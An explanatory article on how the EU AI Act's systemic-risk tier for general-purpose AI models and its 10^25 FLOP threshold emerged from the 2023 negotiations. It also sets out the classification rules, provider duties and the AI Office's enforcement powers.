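# How the EU AI Act got its systemic-risk tier for general-purpose AI models: the December 2023 compromise and the 10^25 FLOP threshold

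## What was in dispute when the final negotiations began?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. The best-known examples are the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Every company that supplies such a model has some light duties, mostly concerning documentation. Companies have to do considerably more if their models pose "systemic risk", which in the Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model normally falls into this systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

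The systemic-risk tier dates from the political deal of December 2023. The Commission's original proposal had nothing like it, and neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for it in that form. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models until the last weeks of the negotiations, and people have argued ever since about whether the negotiators chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold to spare Mistral, a French start-up. Most of those involved in 2023 said "foundation model" where the Act now has "general-purpose AI model", but for practical purposes the terms mean the same thing.

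### Who makes an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposed laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then each decide what changes they want. Both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. Their negotiators settle the differences in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's side in the AI Act negotiations.

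The country that holds the Council's presidency negotiates on the Council's behalf. The presidency rotates every six months, and Spain held it from July to December 2023. Because the presidency speaks for 27 governments, it cannot make concessions on its own and gets its mandate from Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. On 28 November 2023, for example, eight days before the last scheduled trilogue, the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), with draft articles and numbered questions about what each government could accept.

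How much one government's objection matters depends on the voting rule, which for most laws is a qualified majority in the Council. According to the Council's explanatory page *Qualified majority*, at least 55 percent of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Thirteen states of any size can therefore block a law. A smaller group can also block one if it represents more than 35 percent of the population, but it must include at least four states, so three cannot do it alone, however large they are. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain the four-state minimum as a limit on the power of larger states to block proposals together.

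In 2023 Germany had about 84 million inhabitants, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, together some 47 percent of an EU population of about 448 million. The three were therefore well past the 35 percent mark for a blocking minority but one country short. Any fourth state, even one as small as Malta, could complete it by voting no or abstaining, because an abstention counts as a vote against.

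### The 2021 proposal

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. It followed the pattern of EU product-safety law and sorted AI by intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed a longer list of uses as high-risk, including border control and the courts. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity before selling them. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to fall under these rules. Of the remaining systems, some, such as chatbots, would have minimum transparency duties, and others, such as spam filters, would have none (Pingen 2021).

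Nearly all the duties fell on the "provider", the company that puts a finished AI system on the market. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) listed firms that only supplied a pre-trained model for someone else's system among the third parties that "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the provider. This was less careless than it looks now. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, points out that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models that do one job, such as classifying images, and assumed that a provider building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. Because the law worked from a list of purposes, it had no obvious place for a model without a particular purpose.

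### The Council's position and Parliament's

Governments noticed the gap within months, and *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces the drafts that followed. In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an article that exempted general-purpose AI from the law unless someone sold or used it for an application the law covered. The French presidency of early 2022 instead put certain obligations on general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency kept that approach and brought the Council to a common position.

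That position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added an Article 4b, under which certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI systems, though not directly. The Commission would first consult, carry out an impact assessment and then adopt an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, specifying how the requirements should apply. The Council's covering note justified this instrument on the grounds that the member states would "keep the final say". It also postponed the decision on what model makers would have to do. *Regulating Foundation Models* describes the implementing act as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were already diverging, and adds that a maker could have escaped the rules altogether by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use. Coreper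 approved the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had more than 100 million users. The 2021 scheme had few rules for it, because chatbots were a standard example of a system with minimal duties. But people used ChatGPT for legal questions, homework, computer code and much else that OpenAI had not specified, while other companies paid for access to the underlying models and built products on them without seeing how they worked. The Council had just settled its position. Parliament was behind schedule and had not yet settled its own, and its members spent the spring of 2023 writing rules for the models themselves.

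Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its official summary, records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The full text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, contains a new Article 28b on foundation models. Before putting such a model on the market, its maker would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document whatever risks remained;
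- use only datasets that had gone through suitable governance, including checks for bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- reduce energy use in line with technical standards, and make consumption measurable;
- write documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
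- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Makers of models for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure users knew they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Parliament's Article 28b had no threshold, so it covered a start-up's first foundation model and open-source models as well as GPT-4. Parliament did exclude simpler models that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks, and it stated in a recital that the article's duties did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk. Its approach was still very different from the Council's, because it applied to a model before anyone had built a system on it, while the Council's rules started from systems that might end up in a high-risk use. In a November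 note, the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that the two approaches "focus on different parts of the AI value chain".

### Should the law bind the maker of a model?

The underlying dispute was whether the law should bind whoever makes a model or only those who put it to a risky use, and reasonable people still disagree about this.

The argument for binding model makers was that the companies building on their models have too little control over them. Take a small company that builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of someone else's model. It cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and if it reaches the model over the internet, it may not know when the maker has changed it. A law that binds only this company gives it duties it cannot carry out. Parliament made a similar argument in its recitals, citing the downstream company's lack of control and the resulting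 imbalance of power. In the last days of the negotiations, Stanford CRFM, a research centre for foundation models at Stanford University, likewise called it "myopic" to place the whole burden on application developers, because model makers can often dictate the terms of a contract. It is also wasteful, since a thousand companies would each have to probe the same model for the same faults. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, also wanted duties on the makers.

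A list of regulated uses also misses some harms, though these may be too narrow a category to justify a whole law. OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4 discussed disinformation, cybersecurity and the proliferation of weapons. Someone who uses a chatbot to help with an attack has not deployed a high-risk system as the 2021 proposal defined it, and would be unlikely to comply with the rules even if he had. Only the model's developer might be able to reduce that risk in advance.

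The case for regulating only uses is that the same model can summarise the minutes of a meeting or rank asylum claims. The second use is the dangerous one, and the model's maker may never learn of it. Parliament itself wrote, in a recital on high-risk systems, that deployers are best placed to understand how a system is actually used and can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. France, Germany and Italy made a related argument in a joint paper. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they held that rules on applications kept the Act technology-neutral and risk-based.

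Article 28b also required things that nobody quite knew how to measure, such as an appropriate level of interpretability. Parliament conceded in another recital that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development.

Another concern was that strict rules would leave European companies further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Kohn and van Neerven describe this fear at two companies in particular, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023. It had about twenty employees, had raised 105 million euros in June, and in September had released Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone could download. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was larger and sold its Luminous language models to businesses and public authorities. It had just received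 a funding commitment of $500 million.

Stanford CRFM doubted that the cost was so great. It assessed a list of disclosure duties and judged that each would cost a developer little, or only somewhat more than it was already spending. But the estimate left out lawyers' pay, and CRFM said it could not confidently estimate the cost of the heavier duties it proposed for high-impact models. The cost objection is therefore weak against documentation duties and stronger against the open-ended parts of Article 28b, such as the duty to reduce risks to democracy.

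A law can bind both the makers and the users of a model, each for what they control. The negotiators still had to settle how much to require of makers and whether to require the same of all of them.

### Training compute and FLOP

A law that sets stricter requirements for the most powerful models needs a way to identify them. One candidate was training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, warns against confusing this total with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform per second.

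For language models a simple approximation gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

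Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B of July 2024:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the 10^25 in the Act.

Heim lists several reasons a compute threshold appeals to regulators. A company can estimate its training compute before training starts, and cannot easily reduce it without weakening the model. Ten times the compute also costs roughly ten times as much, so a high threshold mostly catches companies with a lot of money. He treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny and thinks rules on use should deal with many of AI's effects on society. He concedes that the link between compute and risk is perhaps the most controversial part of the case, and better algorithms can get the same performance from less compute over time.

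## How did the Spanish presidency and the Commission reach a deal?

The Commission brought the idea of stricter rules for only some models into the negotiations. At the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October 2023, it suggested, though only orally, what it called "a two-tier compromise solution". According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which passed on reporting by the news service Contexte, all makers of foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face heavier obligations, such as outside audits.

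The tiered approach would give Parliament rules for the models themselves while exempting smaller companies from most of them. According to Gulf News' *It's a similar tiered approach*, which relied on unnamed people close to the talks, the negotiators wanted to use the tiers to regulate models like GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

### The options paper of October

The Spanish presidency took up the idea in a note to the ambassadors on 17 October. The Council of the EU note offered "potential landing zones" without any legal drafting, and the presidency asked for early reactions before the next trilogue a week later. A trade association opposed to the plan described it in more detail. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement issued together with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, lists three tiers:

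- all foundation models, whose makers would document the model and its training, run benchmarks and do internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- "very capable" foundation models, identified by computing power, which vetted outsiders would also red-team;
- general-purpose AI systems in wide use, identified by their number of business or retail users.

A compute threshold was under discussion by mid-October, but its level was not settled. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* puts the range being considered at 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range would have covered very modest models, since by the usual approximation, training a model with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes more than 10^21 FLOP. The top matched the simple cut-off that a prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models had suggested as an example.

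The companies disliked the threshold at any level. The European AI Forum argued that training compute has no bearing on the risk a model poses, and that a fixed number would need constant updating and be easy to get around. It wanted to distinguish open models from closed ones instead, with outside red-teaming only for closed models. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google accepted that larger models tend to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. It added that a FLOP count could not distinguish between two models with equal compute if one had been tested for safety throughout and the other hardly at all. Google preferred to classify models by their performance in tests, much as cars are rated by crash tests.

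The difficulty with this approach was that, as Google conceded, no established benchmarks existed for this purpose. Google wanted to leave them to voluntary codes. The negotiators needed a criterion they could write into law within weeks, and a FLOP count was available.

The fourth trilogue took place on the evening of 24 October. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Despite progress on foundation models* that negotiators had made progress on these models and would meet again on 6 December, which they hoped would be the last meeting. According to Kohn and van Neerven, an agreement on tiers initially seemed likely.

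### The breakdown of 10 November

In early November the presidency began turning the options into legal text. Kohn and van Neerven describe a draft of 5 November that set transparency duties for all foundation models and also required makers of the most powerful ones, now called "high-impact", to register them and assess systemic risks. On 7 November the presidency added a draft on enforcement. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* notes that there would also be a scientific panel.

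The talks broke down that Friday. France and Germany led a push to withdraw the whole approach to foundation models. They argued that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told the IAPP the following week that on leaving the room he would have put the chance of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". By Wednesday he was back to even odds. Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called foundation models the "most difficult" issue and spoke of "strong forces at play".

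Both sides had reason to keep negotiating. European elections were due in June 2024, and Tudorache regarded 6 December 2023 as the last date for a deal. His co-negotiator, Benifei, pointed to the American executive order on AI, the British safety summit and the G7's code of conduct, all from that autumn, and wanted the EU to produce something of its own.

### The three-country paper

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against putting rules for foundation models in the Act. They argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" (quoted in Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of what they called "un-tested norms".

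"Mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction, and it is debatable how mandatory the scheme would have been. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. But Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, and that the EU would create a penalty regime only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of them. A developer could therefore ignore its code for some time without legal consequences.

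The three governments also objected to treating large and small companies differently. According to The Decoder, an earlier idea would have made the code binding only on the major providers, mostly American, and the three feared that this would reduce trust in smaller European ones. In November, France's declared aim was to keep binding rules off foundation models generally. That aim and the objection to unequal treatment both suggest that France was not simply looking for a threshold high enough to leave Mistral out.

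An unnamed parliament official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war," but Parliament's formal reply was milder. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that Benifei had already said on 15 November that leaving the matter to a future AI body and secondary legislation might unblock the talks, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario". By 27 November, Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept codes of conduct if the law also imposed certain duties. All model makers would have to give the companies building on their models the technical information they needed. Models with systemic risk would also face binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. Parliament also suggested criteria for distinguishing models, which could be updated as the technology changed. Its conditions for accepting tiers were thus fairly clear,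 and much less demanding than its June position.

### The Commission's compromise

The Commission circulated a compromise on Sunday 19 November, the day after the three-country paper. *EU AI Act update* (2023), on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes it as an attempt to stop the disagreement from derailing the whole Act. The compromise kept the two tiers but replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI", and it distinguished a general-purpose model from a system built on one. According to the summary in *EU AI legislation*, makers of models with systemic risk would have transparency and risk-mitigation duties, accompanied by codes of practice.

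The codes were what the three governments had asked for, and the tiers gave Parliament a place in the law for binding duties. The negotiators had not yet agreed how binding those duties would be. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the presidency told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes, and the meeting ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

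The presidency's next draft, a Council of the EU note dated the following day, 28 November, was less rigid. It contained legal duties for all general-purpose AI models and additional ones for models with systemic risk. The presidency described these duties to the ambassadors as "very limited obligations". Makers could comply by following an approved code of practice. Those who didn't follow the code would have to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, which could include another self-regulatory scheme.

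This draft also set numerical thresholds. A model would have belonged to the top tier if it had "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, or if it had a significant impact on the EU market through its reach. The draft would have presumed the first above 10^26 FLOP of training compute and the second at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A widely used model could therefore have landed in the top tier with very little training compute.

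The presidency also asked the ambassadors what concessions it could make. It asked whether they would accept energy measurements in the codes for systemic-risk models and an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. It also asked where the Commission could amend the law's details, including the FLOP threshold, by delegated act rather than implementing act. The presidency preferred implementing acts, which give governments more say, but warned that it would have to accept some delegated acts to satisfy Parliament. It did not ask about lowering the threshold.

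The ambassadors debated the issue on Friday 1 December. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), France still opposed strict regulation, while other countries, including the two that had signed its paper, were somewhat more flexible. The presidency said it was confident of bringing all three back behind a common position. The member states approved a revised mandate that day, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*. This gave the presidency a position for the last trilogue, although France was clearly unenthusiastic.

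### Where the 10^25 figure appears

The earliest available draft with the 10^25 FLOP threshold is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name is dated 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. On 28 November the threshold had been 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been below the November threshold but is well above the December one.

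The drafts do not make clear whether the Commission, Parliament or a government asked for the lower figure of 10^25. They do show that the negotiators were working on a Commission text, because according to a heading, bold type marks changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2".

In the same text, the drafters stopped the threshold of 10,000 business users from automatically placing a model in the top tier. They moved it to an annex, as one of the criteria the Commission would consider when deciding whether to place an individual model in that tier. They apparently worked in a hurry, since one clause still refers to a point in the classification article that they had just deleted. For a company with many customers and modest computing power, the removal of this automatic test could matter more than any change in the FLOP figure.

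Other changes moved the text towards Parliament's position. Adversarial testing and reporting on energy use became legal duties for the top tier. Model evaluation, which the November draft had required of every provider, now applied only to that tier. The Commission could amend the threshold by delegated act. It could also write the detailed rules itself if no adequate code of practice was ready in time, so companies could no longer avoid those rules by failing to agree on a code.

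The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Models covered | Top tier | What is binding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency drafts, 5 and 7 November | All foundation models | "High-impact" models | Transparency for all; registration and risk assessment for the top tier | The Commission alone for certain duties |
| Three-country paper, 18 November | All foundation models | None | Model cards and codes of conduct, with no initial penalties | A European body drawing up guidelines |
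| Presidency draft, 28 November | All general-purpose AI models | Above 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 business users, or an AI Office decision | Limited duties in law, with codes as a way to comply | The Commission alone, through an AI Office, with fines |
| Compromise text, 6 December | All general-purpose AI models, with exemptions for open-source ones | Above 10^25 FLOP, or a decision using wider criteria | Stronger duties for the top tier, with codes as a way to comply | The AI Office within the Commission |

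### The final trilogue

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December, and its first session ran for 22 hours. When the negotiators paused at 1 p.m. on Thursday, they had provisionally agreed on the rules for general-purpose AI models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed Euractiv's account the same day, including the 10^25 threshold and the open-source exemption. The negotiators resumed at 9 a.m. on Friday and spent the day mostly on banned practices and the police use of AI, such as live facial recognition. They reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks.

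During the talks, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the model rules as close to the Commission's proposal, which had tried to reconcile the presidency's tiers with the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted. After the deal, Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Both descriptions are defensible, because the Commission's compromise supplied the structure and Parliament got binding duties within it. The three countries also got codes, but as an aid to complying with the law rather than the substitute for it that they had wanted.

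*Regulating Foundation Models* also finds precedents for parts of the deal in existing EU law. The Digital Services Act already imposed basic duties on all online platforms and heavier duties on very large platforms. A company's right to argue that its model does not belong in the top tier resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the biggest technology companies. Reusing familiar arrangements probably helped because the negotiators had little time.

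The European Commission (2023) called the result "binding but balanced" in its statement on the deal. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission also told journalists that 10^25 FLOP was only an "initial threshold", to be combined with other benchmarks over time.

### Artigas, Breton and the others

Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, represented the presidency and called the agreement a "historical achievement" when she announced it. Her government wrote the October options, the November drafts and the questions to the ambassadors, and mediated with the governments that objected. These documents carry the presidency's name, so they do not show which ideas were hers.

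The deal rests on two suggestions by Commission officials, the tiers in October and the compromise in November. Thierry Breton's responsibilities as commissioner for the internal market included the Act, but contemporary accounts credit the November compromise to the Commission as an institution, and there is no good evidence that he personally wrote it or chose the threshold. The evidence is clearer for Benifei and Tudorache, who accepted tiers and codes but insisted on duties that a company could not replace with a voluntary commitment.

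### Resistance after the deal

President Emmanuel Macron criticised the agreement in a speech in Toulouse on 11 December. He warned that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented, and complained that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models. His criticism mattered because the governments still had to approve the text.

Bertuzzi (2024), who followed the negotiations for Euractiv, reports that the French, German and Italian governments received the deal coldly. Governments tried to influence it informally while officials worked on the recitals, but they had little room because the articles were closed. Belgium took over the presidency in January and presented the final text to the other governments on 24 January as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and looked for enough allies to win concessions or even reject the deal.

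Germany's decision ended that attempt. Volker Wissing, its liberal digital minister, was isolated within his coalition and dropped his reservations in late January. Without Germany, France and Italy had only about 28 percent of the EU's population. To block the law, they would have needed at least two more countries, with some 30 million people between them. Italy did not want a fight either, because it had just taken over the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and had no leading AI start-up to defend. Even the French government was divided, according to Bertuzzi. The economy ministry opposed the text, but the culture ministry wanted its protections for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked its exceptions for the police.

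The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. *Classification of general purpose AI models as general purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces the version they endorsed, in which the Commission, rather than the AI Office as in the December text, decides whether to place an individual model in the top tier.

France voted in favour "with strict conditions". It wanted the Act applied in a way that did not hold back competitive European models, protected trade secrets and avoided overburdening companies with the rules for high-risk systems. It also asked for a reassessment of the threshold and criteria for systemic-risk models. These demands concerned how the Commission should apply the Act and did not change its text. The Commission would be able to change the threshold by delegated act, so it could grant the request for a reassessment without reopening the Act.

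## Which models fall in the systemic-risk tier, and what must their makers do?

The rules from the December deal form Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) of the AI Act. A model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides it belongs there.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it has been in force since 27 July. The Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Articles 51, 52 or 53, so classification and the basic duties still follow the 2024 wording.

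### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model falls in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet this condition under Article 51(2), so no tests are needed. A model trained with less can still qualify if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, show that it meets the condition.

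That standard rises as the best models improve, but the FLOP threshold changes only if the Commission amends it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to do so by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

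This is a duty, but the Commission decides when a change has become necessary. Its overview page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place an individual model in the tier under Article 51(1)(b), even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. In both cases it has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what it must take into account:

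- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
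- the number of registered end-users.

The criteria have no fixed weights, and a model need not meet any particular number of them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* bases the decision on an overall assessment. Having 10,000 business users therefore creates only a presumption about reach.

The European Commission can designate a strong model as systemic-risk even if better algorithms have kept its training compute below the threshold. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in such cases. But designation requires the Commission to notice the model, gather evidence and defend its decision, whereas the compute threshold requires only a calculation by the company.

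### Notification and rebuttal

Suppose a Canadian company plans to train a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. A company has to reserve chips and money well before such a training run, so it will usually know in advance and may notify the Commission before the model exists.

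The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count. The company may multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it actually achieves. With 10,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, it would need about 58 days (5 million seconds):

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,000,000 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

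The company may instead estimate the total from the model's architecture and training data. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent, which makes no difference to this company because 30 percent less would still be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold.

The count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the main run and 2 × 10^24 in further training would therefore exceed the 10^25 threshold.

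The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuning someone else's model does not automatically give a company a provider's duties. The guidelines' rule of thumb is one third of the original training compute, so a customer would have to use about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the Canadian model before it became a provider. The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as a marker of whether a model that generates language counts as general-purpose at all. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the criteria in the guidelines are indicative and that the Commission declined to give an exhaustive method.

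The Canadian company may argue, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. By late 2026 its best argument would probably be that a model of this size is well behind the most advanced ones, and it would need test results to support this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

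A company gains little legally by not notifying the Commission, because the Commission can designate a model it discovers by other means. Companies whose models the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If refused, they can ask again after another six months. The reassessment clause doesn't mention companies that crossed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

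Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's overview page has the guidelines, a template and the code of practice, but no such list. Some websites name models that the Commission has supposedly designated, but these claims are unreliable unless a Commission decision or list supports them.

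### Duties of all providers

The Canadian company has the same basic duties as the maker of a much smaller model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must:

- write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies building on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
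- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' refusal to have their works mined for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A small firm building on someone else's model therefore no longer depends entirely on what the maker chooses to disclose.

Makers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties. To qualify, they must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Canadian company would still have both documentation duties if it made its model open-source.

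The compromise text of 6 December 2023 required energy reporting only for models in the top tier. The final Act extends this duty to ordinary models, apart from exempt open-source ones, by including known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation listed in Annex XI. The Commission can set the measurement method by delegated act.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts the model on the market (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities for ten years. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the relationship and tell the AI Office why. Open-source makers are also exempt from appointing a representative, unless their model is in the systemic-risk tier.

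### Extra duties in the systemic-risk tier

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the four duties that come with the tier. The company must evaluate its model using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its sale or its use. If there is a serious incident, it must report what happened and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". And it must have adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

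These duties are close to what Parliament wanted for all foundation models in June 2023, though Parliament's list was longer. They are also almost as open-ended. Article 55 does not define an adequate level of cybersecurity, for instance, or how far a company must reduce a risk. The code of practice was meant to fill in such details.

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states have since confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the small number of companies with models in the systemic-risk tier.

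If the Canadian company signs the code, it has to finalize a safety and security framework within four weeks of its notification. The framework describes the risks the company will look for and the levels at which it will act. The company tests the model during development and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains that decision. Afterwards it monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

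The company may refuse to sign the code, but it then has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing does not give it complete legal certainty either, because under Article 55 only European harmonised standards, which are technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, create a presumption that a company complies. Until such standards exist, companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance.

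### The AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, a few months before the Act became law. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission, so it is not an independent regulator. The Commission, which proposed the tiers in 2023, therefore also reviews the threshold, designates models and fines companies.

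The Act gives it four main powers over model makers:

- under Article 91, it can demand documents and information;
- under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it for that purpose;
- under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- under Article 101, it can impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be more than a young company's entire annual sales.

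The Omnibus kept the Commission's exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The AI Office already supervised AI systems that providers built on their own general-purpose models, and the Omnibus extended its competence to systems from other companies in the same group, with some exceptions. The Commission also takes on supervision of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

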